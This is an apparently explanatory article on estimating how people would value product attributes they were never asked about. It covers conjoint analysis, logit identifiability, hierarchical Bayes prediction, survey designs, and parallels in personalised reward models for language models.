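# Inferring how people would value attributes they were never asked about

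## Attributes, part-worths and what choices cannot reveal

Preference measurement uses what people choose or say to estimate how much they want something. Companies use it to design and price products, and researchers use much the same methods in transport, agriculture and health care. The methods break each option down into attributes, which are features on which options differ, such as a phone's storage. Each value an attribute takes, such as 256 GB, is called a level. Someone who pays extra for the phone with more storage reveals a little about what storage is worth to them, but nothing about the value of a feature that both phones share.

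This gap is common because new features keep appearing. A phone maker may want to know what buyers would pay for a recycled casing when every phone in its survey had an ordinary one. A software assistant that shops for someone will encounter features its owner never had to choose between. An *unasked attribute* is one that did not vary in any question a given person answered. Predicting how that person would value it requires information from outside their answers.

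### A question about two phones

Conjoint analysis, which market researchers took up in the early 1970s, is the main tool for measuring preferences over attributes. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) defines it as any "decompositional" method, in which people judge whole products described by preset attribute levels and the analyst infers the worth of each level from those judgments. Early studies collected ratings or rankings. Most studies now ask people to pick one option from a small set, and *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Eggers, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) puts this form at over 80% of applications.

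Suppose, as an invented example, that a phone maker asks a buyer which of these two phones they would take:

| | Phone A | Phone B |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 256 GB | 128 GB |
| Repairability | Sealed body | Owner can replace battery and screen |
| Price | $600 | $570 |

Repairability is one of the attributes in the question, but the casing is not, because every phone in the maker's survey has an ordinary one. A careful questionnaire states which features are the same for every option. Eggers and colleagues give a sample question in which two ebook readers differ in storage, screen size and colour, and people are told to assume that both have the same self-lit screen, WiFi and three weeks of battery life.

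Researchers usually have to leave some attributes out. Three attributes with three levels each and one with four already make 108 possible products, and people tire, so choice-based studies typically use fewer than seven attributes. Studies can also collect too few answers for the attributes they do include. According to figures that Green and Srinivasan cite, the average commercial study of the 1980s had people judge 16 product descriptions built from eight attributes with three levels each. Estimating a separate value for every level means finding 17 unknowns from 16 judgements. A real phone has dozens of features, so any survey short enough for people to finish will leave most of them out.

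### Utility, part-worths and the logit formula

Conjoint analysis rests on a simple picture of choice. Each option has a utility for the buyer, a number for how much they want it, and the buyer takes the option with the highest. Utility has a systematic part, V, which depends on the attributes, and a random part, which covers everything the analyst has not modelled: fatigue, passing moods, omitted features. In the standard model the systematic part is a sum:

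V = (part-worth of the storage level) + (part-worth of the repairability level) + (price coefficient × price)

A *part-worth* is the amount that one level of an attribute adds to or takes from a person's utility for an option. Part-worths are always relative to something. A common convention picks one level of each attribute as the reference and fixes its part-worth at zero, so let 128 GB and the sealed body be the reference levels here. Say that for this buyer 256 GB has a part-worth of 0.8, owner repair has a part-worth of 0.5, and each extra dollar of price takes away 0.02. Then:

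V(A) = 0.8 + 0 − 0.02 × 600 = −11.2

V(B) = 0 + 0.5 − 0.02 × 570 = −10.9

The negative totals mean nothing in themselves, since only the gap of 0.3 in favour of B affects the choice. To turn that gap into a probability the analyst needs an assumption about the random part. The usual one (independent draws from a bell-like but slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution) leads to the *logit model*:

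P(B) = exp V(B) / (exp V(A) + exp V(B))

The probability that a buyer chooses an option is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' utilities. For this buyer, P(B) is about 0.57, a mild preference for the repairable phone.

In practice, the analyst observes people's choices and estimates the part-worths from them. The *likelihood* is the product of the model's probabilities for all the choices people made, and it measures how well a given set of part-worths fits. The estimates are the part-worths that make it largest. Eggers and colleagues illustrate this with simulated answers from 200 people to ten questions each about ebook readers. With every part-worth at zero, which amounts to guessing, the logarithm of the likelihood is −2772.6. The best-fitting part-worths raise it to −2277.8.

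### Willingness to pay

A part-worth of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, because utility has no natural unit. The logit model fixes the size of the random part, so the estimated coefficients are larger for someone who chooses consistently than for someone who wavers, even when both weigh the attributes in the same proportions. The *scale* is the overall size of the measured utilities relative to the random part.

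Converting part-worths to money removes the problem. If the buyer gets a repairable phone instead of a sealed one and the price rises by D dollars, their utility changes by 0.5 − 0.02 × D, which is zero when D = 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. Repairability is therefore worth $25 to this buyer, and extra storage, with a part-worth of 0.8, is worth $40. These amounts are the buyer's *willingness to pay*, the price rise that exactly cancels the gain from an attribute. It equals the attribute's part-worth divided by the size of the price coefficient. If the buyer were twice as consistent, the part-worth of repairability would be 1.0 and the price coefficient −0.04, so willingness to pay would still be $25.

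Dividing by the price coefficient makes sense only if utility falls linearly with price, at least over the range in question. The coefficient is negative, so dividing by it directly, as Eggers and colleagues do, gives liked features negative amounts. In their data, white, the preferred colour, comes out at −€8.57 and silver, the least liked, at €8.50. Willingness to pay is always for a change from one level to another. With the signs reversed, these figures mean that people would pay about €17 to move from silver to white.

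### When an attribute never varies

Now add the casing to the phone model. Let z be 1 for a recycled casing and 0 for an ordinary one, and let g be the part-worth of the recycled casing. If every phone in a question has the same casing, each phone's utility gains the same term, g × z, and the logit formula becomes:

P(B) = exp(V(B) + gz) / (exp(V(A) + gz) + exp(V(B) + gz))

Since exp(V + gz) equals exp(V) × exp(gz), the factor exp(gz) appears in the top line and in both terms of the bottom line. It cancels, and what remains is the formula from before:

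P(B) = exp V(B) / (exp V(A) + exp V(B))

The casing's part-worth cancels out because both phones have the same casing, whether ordinary or recycled. If both had recycled casings and g were 3, a value of $150, the utilities would be −8.2 and −7.9, but the gap would still be 0.3 and the probability still 0.57. Eggers and colleagues make the same point about the ebook example, where colour does not affect the decision if both devices are black.

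The likelihood is a product of such probabilities, so it does not contain g either, and plotted against g it is a flat line. In an ordinary small survey, the likelihood has a peak, perhaps a broad one, and each new answer tends to sharpen it. Here, ten thousand more questions of the same type would multiply the likelihood by ten thousand more factors without g, and the line would stay flat. Only a question that offers different casings would help. Statistical software has to guard against this problem, and the documentation for one widely used package, SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, says that the program issues a warning when it finds a variable that does not change among the alternatives.

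Adding a "neither" option, as surveys commonly do, does not get around this result. The casing term no longer cancels completely when a buyer can decline both phones, because "neither" has no casing. But "neither" has its own coefficient, an *alternative-specific constant*, which absorbs the average effect of everything about an option that was not measured. Raising both gz and that constant by 1 leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices fix only the difference between the two. In the ebook data, the constant for buying nothing is −0.532. That figure combines the appeal of paper books with that of WiFi, the self-lit screen and everything else the devices had in common, and no calculation on those choices can separate them.

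The other is interaction, where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. Perhaps people who can open and fix a phone care more about doing so when the casing is recycled. The extra term would not cancel, because repairability varied. It would merge with the part-worth of repairability, so the 0.5 from the survey would be the value of repairability *in a phone with an ordinary casing*. Interaction makes the problem slightly worse, because the casing's own value is still unknown and a measured value may also change when the casing does.

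### The same problem in machines that learn from people

AI systems often learn a *reward function* from human choices or demonstrations. The function scores outcomes, and the system then tries to maximise that score. Many of the models used for this are effectively logit models, so they have the same flat likelihood. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. If two reward functions produce the same preferences between courses of behaviour, no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

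They add that this does no harm as long as every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in use. The phone example meets this condition only while all phones have ordinary casings. If a shopping assistant has to choose between two phones that are identical except that one has a recycled casing and costs $15 more, the more expensive phone is the better buy if g is above 0.3 and the worse buy if g is below it. The survey fits both cases equally well.

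The same problem arises when robots learn from demonstrations, where it can have a second cause. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Later the robot keeps the cup level but goes uncomfortably near the laptop. Sometimes this happens because a feature stayed constant throughout training, as in the phone survey. Here the distance varied, but the person was not attending to it, which has the same effect on the likelihood, because any true weight on distance fits the demonstrations equally well. The demonstrations therefore cannot show whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just not attending to it. Follow-up questions can fail in the same way. In the model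 of choices between two robot movements in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a question yields no information if the movements match on every feature the person is attending to. Acting on a weight that training did not determine is dangerous, so researchers devised inverse reward design, a method that keeps the system uncertain about such weights.

### What fills the gap

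In a Bayesian analysis, any estimate of g must come from the prior. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. Because the likelihood is flat in g, multiplying by it leaves the prior unchanged. A computer will still print a posterior for the casing, with a mean and an interval, but it will be the same as the prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch": the analysis always runs with a proper prior, one that is a real probability distribution, but the data are uninformative about some quantities. Trying to express no opinion by spreading belief evenly over all real numbers is not a safe alternative, because such a prior is not a real probability distribution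 and the posterior may not be one either.

The survey can change the estimate only indirectly, through the other parameters. As Gustafson explains in *Concluding Thoughts*, if a parameter is missing from the likelihood, the data don't change its distribution *given the other parameters*. But the data do change beliefs about those other parameters, and if the prior ties the missing parameter closely to them, beliefs about it change too.

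Suppose the phone maker's analyst believes that people value a recycled casing at 40% of what they value repairability, give or take a part-worth of 0.2. Before the survey, the buyer's part-worth for repairability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the casing is vague too. The survey then puts repairability at 0.5, which narrows the estimate for the casing to 0.2, or $10, give or take $10. No number of further questions about storage and repairability would reduce that $10 margin or show whether 40% was the right figure. If the analyst had said 10%, the same survey would have supported a value of $2.50.

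Methods for valuing unasked attributes in effect try to find that 40%, or to replace it with something better grounded. How well they can work depends on what is unknown.

The mildest case is an untested level of an attribute that the survey did include. The maker may want to price a phone with 512 GB when its survey stopped at 256 GB. Because storage varied, the choices contain information about it, and the analyst has to add the shape of a curve. Green and Srinivasan describe the usual candidates: a straight line, a line plus a squared term that allows for a best level somewhere in the middle, and separate part-worths joined by straight segments. These often agree well enough within the measured range but can diverge quickly beyond it. In the simulated ebook data of Eggers and colleagues, the part-worths for 4, 8 and 16 GB are −0.389, −0.051 and 0.440. Extending their straight-line fit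 to 32 GB makes the extra 16 GB worth about €38. If going from 16 to 32 GB instead adds as much value as going from 8 to 16 GB, the figure is about €18. The squared-term curve for screen size passes almost exactly through the values for 5, 6 and 7 inches, but it implies that an 8-inch screen is worth about €108 less than a 6-inch one, which is hard to believe for devices priced between €79 and €139.

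With the recycled casing there is no curve to extend, and the source of the missing link depends on who was asked what.

Other buyers may have chosen between recycled and ordinary casings in a different version of the survey or in an earlier year. If so, their answers show how a taste for recycled casings relates to a taste for repairability or storage. A hierarchical model, which treats each person's part-worths as a draw from a population, can apply that pattern to the buyer who was never asked. The analyst can then estimate the 40%, but still has to assume that this buyer resembles the people who answered.

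Even if nobody was asked about a recycled casing, an analyst can still describe it in terms of things people were asked about. A repairable phone means less waste, and so does a recycled casing. If avoiding waste is most of what people like about both, the value of one is a guide to the value of the other. This assumes more, because the link comes from the analyst's description and no one's choices have confirmed it. The description may also be incomplete. People might like a recycled casing partly for how it looks or feels, which storage, repairability and price don't capture.

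Sometimes a new attribute offers something that no measured attribute captures. If the next phone could read its owner's blood sugar through the skin, the maker couldn't use the choices already collected to predict who would value that feature, because a diabetic and a non-diabetic could have given identical answers to every question about storage, repairs and price. The maker would need either knowledge from outside the survey or a new question.

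## Predicting one person's answer from people who were asked

If some of the phone maker's other customers chose between recycled and ordinary casings, the analyst can use their answers instead of guessing how the casing relates to repairability. *Hierarchical Bayes* estimation, used in conjoint analysis since the mid-1990s, does this by estimating each person's part-worths together with the spread of part-worths across the population.

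### A model with two levels

Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, set out the standard version for practitioners. Its lower level is the logit model described earlier, except that each person h now has their own list of part-worths, β_h. The upper level describes how those part-worths vary from person to person:

β_h = Γ z_h + ξ_h, with ξ_h drawn from Normal(0, Λ)

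Here z_h contains a constant and the person's characteristics, such as age and income, and Γ contains the coefficients that turn those characteristics into the average part-worths for people who share them. If the analyst leaves the characteristics out, Γ z_h is the population mean. ξ_h is the part that the characteristics don't explain, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix Λ contains the variance of each part-worth across people and the covariance of every pair. Predictions about an unasked attribute depend heavily on those covariances.

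Γ and Λ are also unknown, so they need priors. Analysts usually give Γ a very wide normal prior and Λ an inverse Wishart prior, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. These choices can matter a good deal. In the proceedings of a 2007 conference, published by the conjoint software maker Sawtooth Software (2008), Well Howell compared several packages on three datasets and found that fit depended strongly on how the analyst tuned the priors.

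### Fitting it by simulation

No formula gives the posterior directly, so a program simulates draws from it with a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from arbitrary values and then cycles through these steps:

1. For each person in turn, draw new part-worths, given that person's answers and the current population mean and covariance.
2. Given everyone's current part-worths and Λ, draw a new Γ.
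3. Given the part-worths and Γ, draw a new Λ.
4. Go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 use only the part-worths from step 1, not the survey answers. They amount to computing an average and a spread, with some randomness added.

Step 1 takes more work. The program proposes a small random change to a person's part-worths, then scores the old and new values. Each score is the probability of that person's answers given the part-worths, multiplied by how common such part-worths are in the population. The program always accepts a change that raises the score, and it accepts one that lowers the score with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. After enough cycles, the draws settle into the posterior. Allenby and colleagues fitted the model to a bank's survey of 946 customers about credit cards. They ran 20,000 cycles, and the draws settled after about 6,000.

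Because the score is a product, a person with few answers ends up near the population mean. A simplified calculation shows how far. Suppose repairability part-worths average 1.0 across the population with a standard deviation of 1.0, and treat a buyer's answers as one measurement of their own part-worth with standard error s. The estimate is then an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance:

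estimate = (own measurement / s² + 1.0 / 1.0²) / (1 / s² + 1 / 1.0²)

If the buyer's answers alone give an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, the final estimate is 1.8. With a standard error of 1.0, it is 1.5, give or take 0.7. For a buyer who answered no questions about repairability or anything related to it, the estimate is the mean, 1.0. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean *shrinkage*.

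Using other people's answers makes estimates for individuals much more accurate. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) simulated groups of 150 consumers who each rated 18 or 27 products with six attributes, then compared the estimated part-worths with the ones built into the simulation. The typical error was 0.78 when each consumer was fitted separately, 1.13 when everyone was given the same part-worths, and 0.33 with hierarchical Bayes. The separate fits matched the consumers' original ratings best, which suggests that they were fitting noise. A finite mixture model, which sorts people into segments and treats each person as a weighted blend of them, did about as well as hierarchical Bayes.

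Andrews and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption of a normal distribution is wrong. Hierarchical Bayes still performed well when the true part-worths came from two or three separate clusters, or from skewed distributions. But every simulated consumer had rated every attribute, so their own answers could correct for a wrong assumption about the population, whereas there are no such answers for an attribute a person was never asked about.

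### From repairability to the casing

Let r be a person's part-worth for repairability and g their part-worth for a recycled casing. Suppose r averages 1.0 across the population with a standard deviation of 1.0, g averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations, 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Now split g into a part that moves with r and a remainder, e:

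g − 0.5 = b × (r − 1.0) + e

Choose b so that e has no covariance with r. The covariance of g with r is 0.48, and the first term contributes b times the variance of r, which is 1.0, so b must be 0.48. In a joint normal distribution, two quantities with zero covariance are independent. Knowing r therefore gives no information about e, whose average is zero, and the prediction is

E(g | r) = 0.5 + 0.48 × (r − 1.0)

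The variance of g is 0.8² = 0.64. The part that varies with r accounts for 0.48² × 1.0² = 0.2304 of it. The remaining 0.4096 is the variance of e, so e has a standard deviation of 0.64.

For a buyer whose repairability part-worth is known to be 2.0, the prediction is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.64. If each extra dollar of price lowers utility by 0.02, as in the earlier example, the prediction is equivalent to $49 with a standard deviation of $32. If the correlation were zero, b would also be zero, and the prediction would stay at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8 (equivalent to $25 and $40), however much the analyst learned about repairability.

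The prediction simplifies to 0.02 + 0.48r. Earlier, the analyst had to guess that people value the casing at 40% of repairability, give or take 0.2. The estimate from data is about 48%, give or take 0.64, so the percentage is close to the guess but the margin is about three times as wide. In practice the margin is wider still, because the analyst never knows r exactly. For the buyer whose value for repairability was estimated at 1.5, give or take 0.7, the predicted value for the casing is 0.74, give or take 0.72.

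The formula extends to many attributes. Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta (2003), in *Leveraging Information Across Categories*, give it in matrix form. With 1 marking the part-worths the analyst knows, 2 those to predict, and μ the means:

E(β₂ | β₁) = μ₂ + Λ₂₁ Λ₁₁⁻¹ (β₁ − μ₁)

Var(β₂ | β₁) = Λ₂₂ − Λ₂₁ Λ₁₁⁻¹ Λ₁₂

Step 1 of the simulation does this automatically. Changing an unasked part-worth doesn't change the probability of the person's answers, so its draw depends only on the population distribution.

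The correlation between two part-worths has to be high before knowing one helps much in predicting the other. Knowing one multiplies the standard deviation of the other by √(1 − correlation²). A correlation of 0.3 reduces the standard deviation by 5%, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 20%. Halving it requires a correlation of 0.87.

Respondents to the credit-card survey on average disliked a card from an out-of-state bank (part-worth −3.6) and liked a low annual fee (4.0). Allenby and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between these part-worths, but the variances and covariance they print imply 0.63. With a correlation of 0.63, a customer who likes a low fee one standard deviation more than average has a predicted out-of-state part-worth of −1.3. Knowing the customer's fee part-worth also reduces the standard deviation of the out-of-state part-worth from 3.7 to 2.8. The shift in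 the average is useful, but the bank is still very unsure about any single customer.

Some correlation between part-worths can come from scale. A person who chooses more consistently has larger part-worths for everything, so the part-worths of two features that most people like will be correlated even if the tastes are unrelated. Scale doesn't seem to explain the credit-card result, because it would make the customers with the largest part-worths for a low fee also the most averse to out-of-state banks, and in this survey they were less averse than average.

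Ignoring the covariances can do little harm when people are asked about every attribute. Chapelle and Harchaoui (2004), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, tested a shortcut on 11 commercial surveys with only three to six attributes, few enough to ask everyone about all of them. The shortcut ignores correlations and searches directly for the most probable part-worths, which took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 19 minutes for simulation. It made fewer wrong predictions than full simulation on five surveys, as many on one and more on the other five. For an unasked attribute, however, it would predict the population mean for every person.

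### Some people must answer about both

Respondents' answers can't be used to estimate the correlation of 0.6 if nobody is asked about both repairability and casing. Suppose half of the respondents choose between phones that differ in repairability and price, and the other half between phones that differ in casing and price. To find the probability of one person's answers in the repairability half, the model averages over every value that person might place on casing. This leaves only the distribution of values placed on repairability, with its mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 1.0. Likewise, the other half's answers depend only on the distribution of values placed on casing. The correlation appears in neither distribution, so the likelihood is flat in it, just as it was flat in g when every phone had the same casing.

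Any correlation the software prints therefore comes from the prior. Priors often centre on zero correlation, as Andrews and colleagues' did, and such a prior keeps every buyer's prediction near the population mean.

Asking both halves about a third attribute, such as storage, narrows the possible correlation between repairability and the casing less than one might hope. If storage has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, their correlation with each other could still be anything from −0.5 to 1. Even if both figures were 0.9, the range would be 0.62 to 1.

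So some people have to answer about both attributes, though not necessarily in the same question. Even if 100 people did this and their part-worths were known exactly, a correlation of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and real surveys measure part-worths with a lot of noise. Iyengar and colleagues call the people with complete data a *reference group*. A company can recruit a reference group to answer about every attribute and give everyone else a shorter survey.

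A split questionnaire spreads the questions more evenly across respondents. The researcher divides the attributes into three equal blocks, A, B and C, then gives a third of the respondents A and B, a third A and C, and a third B and C. Each person skips a third of the attributes, but at least a third of the sample answers about any pair of attributes.

Partial-profile designs shorten each question. Some show a different handful of attributes each time, and others show all of them but let only a few differ. In the credit-card survey, each question compared two cards that differed in only two attributes. Each customer answered 13 to 17 questions, which together covered only some of the attributes.

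### Surveys with gaps in them

In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) ran an early test of whether hierarchical Bayes can work with few answers from each person. Ordinary least squares needs more judgements from each person than there are part-worths to estimate. Lenk and colleagues randomly deleted answers from a study in which people had rated complete products. They found that hierarchical Bayes could still recover individual part-worths and their spread when too few answers remained to use least squares.

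They also showed mathematically that if different people get different blocks of products, a researcher can ask each person less and keep the same accuracy by recruiting more people for each block. When tastes vary a lot relative to the noise in people's answers, a fixed budget gives more accurate estimates if it is spent on many people with few questions each. These results assume that shortening a survey does not change the quality of the answers. If long surveys make answers worse, as most research suggests, the case for short ones is stronger. But Lenk and colleagues deleted answers rather than attributes, so a person could lose half their answers and still have rated products that differed in every attribute.

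A simulation by Chrzan (2025), in *Testing Alternative Partial Profile Conjoint Methods*, is closer to the problem of unasked attributes. He took the utilities of 1,000 people from a commercial study with 20 attributes and programmed artificial respondents to choose according to them, with realistic random error. Six hundred of them each answered 12 questions, choosing among three products each time. Chrzan ran the survey three times, once with all 20 attributes, once with the ten that mattered most to each respondent, and once with ten picked at random for each. He then used hierarchical Bayes to estimate everyone's utilities for all 20 attributes, and predicted the choices of the other 400 respondents.

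| Attributes shown to each respondent | Correlation with true utilities | Average error in predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.98 | 6.6 points |
| The 10 most important to them | 0.96 | 10.1 points |
| 10 at random | 0.96 | 7.2 points |

Chrzan was "very surprised" that ten random attributes did so well. The design does provide plenty of overlap, since each pair of attributes appears together for about 24% of respondents, or 142 people. The ten most important attributes did worse at predicting shares, perhaps because the missing answers were no longer random. If only people who care about the casing answer questions about it, the model will fill in values that are too strong for people who don't care about it.

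However, artificial respondents make the method look better than real ones might. They choose exactly as the logit model assumes, and hiding ten attributes doesn't affect how they judge the others, whereas real people may guess at what they can't see. If the original utilities came from a hierarchical model, as is common in commercial work, they already had the kind of pattern that a second hierarchical model is good at finding. But artificial respondents also never tire of reading 20 attributes, which favours the longer survey. Chrzan himself doubts that the random version will work as well with humans.

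The figures also don't isolate the hidden attributes. The 0.96 covers all 20 attributes, including the ten that each respondent saw, and some of it must come from levels that nearly everyone likes or dislikes, which a model can predict without any information about the individual. Market shares are even easier to predict, because errors about different people partly cancel out. A better test would measure how much more accurate the predictions were than the population average on the ten hidden attributes alone.

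### Does it help to know who the person is?

The term Γ z_h lets the prediction depend on personal characteristics, which could help when the person's answers carry little information. In the credit-card survey, these characteristics had modest effects. Fifty extra years of age lowered the part-worth of a low fixed interest rate by 0.85, while the standard deviation of that part-worth among customers of the same age, income and gender was 2.8.

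Two sets of tests in conference proceedings (Sawtooth Software, 2011) found almost no gain in accuracy from adding respondents' characteristics to the model. Keith Sentis and Valerie Geller tried 43 characteristics, one at a time, on five commercial studies with 8,445 respondents in total. The characteristics included demographics, buying habits and attitudes, and none of the three kinds improved predictions of choices held back from the model. Peter Kurz and Stefan Binner found no gain in nearly all of ten other datasets, even after they removed some of the respondents or questions.

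Sentis and Geller also showed how respondents' characteristics can mislead. Adding one to the model made the groups it defined look much more distinct, so they shuffled its values at random among the respondents and fitted the model again. They could then identify a respondent's randomly assigned group from the part-worths 80% of the time, compared with 33% when the model had not used the shuffled values. The effect was larger in smaller samples. An analyst who saw only the fitted part-worths might mistake these differences for real ones.

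The people in these tests had answered choice questions themselves, so their characteristics had less to add. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested the opposite extreme, where people had not been asked about any attribute. They set aside 100 people from each of seven datasets, fitted hierarchical models to everyone else, and predicted those 100 people's choices before seeing any of their answers. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

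| Choice | Without characteristics | With characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Train, car or maglev in Switzerland | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Travel in London | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars in the US | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| New cars in China | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car in the US | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer in the US | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards (the survey above) | 74.1 | 74.5 |

Only London travel and beer show a clear gain. The London data recorded whether people had a driving licence and a car, and the beer survey recorded what people usually drank and paid. These are close to records of earlier choices. Age, gender and income barely helped for credit cards. Relevance alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, since the two new-car surveys recorded daily mileage, access to charging and environmental attitudes, and none of these helped.

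Price may be an exception. Ainslie and Rossi (1998), in *Similarities in Choice Behavior Across Product Categories*, studied households' actual purchases and found that demographics were strongly related to price sensitivity, which was lower in richer households and higher in larger families. Ainslie and Rossi combined purchases from several product categories, which may have made each household's price sensitivity easier to measure.

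### From one product category to another

Shops often know what a customer buys in one category but nothing about what they would want in another. Every attribute in the second category can then be treated as one the customer was never asked about. The formula for the casing still applies, with β₁ as the customer's part-worths in the first category and β₂ as those in the second.

Iyengar and colleagues simulated this with a reference group of 200 households that had bought in both categories and a target group of 100 that had bought only in the first. Each household had two brand coefficients and one price coefficient in each category. They compared their method with a model that did not use data from the first category and predicted the average for everyone.

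When tastes varied widely and the correlations were 0.7, the squared error in the coefficients fell by 38% if the household had made eight purchases in the first category, and by 51% if it had made 24. For correlations of 0.3, the reductions were 10% and 12%. The matrix formula gives the largest possible reductions, 61% for correlations of 0.7 and 17% for 0.3, which would require the analyst to know all three coefficients from the first category exactly.

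More accurate coefficients improved predictions of what people bought only when correlations were high and tastes varied widely. When people have similar tastes, the average already predicts their purchases well, even if a household's history would give a more accurate coefficient.

Estimates of how strongly real categories are linked differ a lot. According to Iyengar and colleagues, Ainslie and Rossi found an average correlation of 0.28 in price sensitivity across five categories, while another team found 0.56 to 0.68 across three. In their own data on breakfast foods and table syrup, the correlation was 0.21, which by itself removes only about 4% of the variance. As they expected, combining the categories helped little. A taste for sturdy or repairable goods might carry over between categories better than price sensitivity does, but checking that would require a reference group.

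### Reward models for many users

AI developers face the same problem when they want a language model to suit different users. The reward model, which scores possible responses, has to predict a new user's preferences from only a few comparisons. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this by placing each user in a space learned from other users.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a 2025 method called LoRe. A pretrained network first turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers. From many users' comparisons, the method learns a small number K of scoring functions, f₁ to f_K, that all users share. A user's reward for a response is then a weighted sum:

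reward = w₁ f₁ + w₂ f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Only the weights differ between users. The logit formula for two options converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that the user prefers one of them. Like covariances in a hierarchical model, the scoring functions let choices about one attribute inform predictions about another. Suppose earlier users who liked short answers also tended to like bullet points, so that one function rewards both. The model then predicts how much a new user values bullet points, even if that user has only chosen between long and short answers.

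Nothing here corresponds to the remainder e, so two users with the same weights get exactly the same value for bullet points, although real people who agree about length may disagree about formatting. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution for a new user and derives the weights from it. This allows for uncertainty about the weights, but not for tastes that no combination of the shared functions can express. Overlap matters here too, because if no earlier user's comparisons involved both length and bullet points, any link between the two comes from the pretrained network or from how the developers set up the training.

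Other methods resemble the finite mixture model more closely. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users and picks the questions that should best show which of them the new user resembles. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes and uses these as priors for new users who have given little feedback.

Tests of these systems often rely on artificial users, which raises the same doubts as Chrzan's simulation. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks, two of which construct users who differ along preset dimensions of response quality and one of which simulates users by combining existing reward models. A method that describes each user as a weighted sum of shared functions should do well on artificial users built in much the same way.

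*One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead used data from real people: 1,287 from PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, and 40 who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. It trained the model on half of each group and treated the other half as new users. This left only 20 people in the Reddit data for learning how tastes vary, though each had labelled thousands of pairs. The test held back users and comparisons, but not attributes, so a new user's few examples could already cover the features that came up later.

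## Valuing a new attribute through attributes already measured

If no customer has ever chosen between a recycled casing and an ordinary one, the analyst has no reference group to learn from. The analyst can still work out what the casing does for its owner, then look for earlier choices that show how much customers value those benefits.

### Goods as bundles of characteristics

The economist Kelvin Lancaster gave this idea its classic form in 1966. He argued that people want goods for their characteristics, such as a meal's nourishment and taste, so a new good is a new combination of characteristics they already know. In the same year, Richard Quandt and William Baumol applied similar reasoning to travel. They described each way of travelling as an "abstract mode", defined by attributes such as speed, cost and frequency. A planner could then forecast demand for a service that didn't exist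 yet by entering its values for those attributes. Small and Winston (1998), in *The Demand for Transportation*, class this model among the early ones that explained the behaviour of whole groups of travellers rather than individuals.

The logit model developed alongside these ideas. In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help analysing how California's highway department chose freeway routes. In *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2001) recalls describing each route by its construction cost, its length and the parkland it would take, and connects this with Lancaster's approach. A planner can measure these attributes for any proposed route before it is built.

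For the recycled casing, the approach splits the unknown part-worth g into pieces:

g = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + u

Each a is the amount of one benefit the casing provides, such as grams of waste avoided, and comes from a description of the casing. Each b is what one unit of that benefit is worth to the buyer, and comes from choices among existing phones. The remainder, u, covers everything else the buyer likes or dislikes about a recycled casing.

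Take the buyer from the first example, whose part-worth for owner repair was 0.5 and who lost 0.02 of utility with each extra dollar of price. Suppose that owner repair saves $15 in repair bills and avoids 200 grams of waste. The $15 accounts for 0.3 of the part-worth. That leaves 0.2 for the waste, or 0.001 per gram. If a recycled casing avoids 100 grams of waste and saves no money, then

g = 0.001 × 100 + u = 0.1 + u

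So the casing is worth $5 plus the remainder, which might include its texture, its colour or a suspicion that recycled plastic cracks.

The $5 estimate depends on the description of repairability as much as on the description of the casing. An analyst who forgot about repair bills would credit the whole 0.5 to waste and value the casing at $12.50. Some people also enjoy fixing things, but the analyst couldn't calculate how much to subtract for that, because one part-worth isn't enough to estimate the values of several benefits. To separate them, the survey needs at least as many attributes as there are benefits with unknown values, and the attributes must provide those benefits in different proportions.

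More data of the old kind would improve the estimates of the b's but not of u, because u cancels out of the logit formula just as g did. Quandt and Baumol's abstract mode, taken strictly, has no remainder, so two services with the same speed, cost and frequency would attract equal numbers of passengers, whatever they were. The best-known test of the characteristics approach shows how much can depend on that assumption.

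### Forecasting a railway from buses and cars

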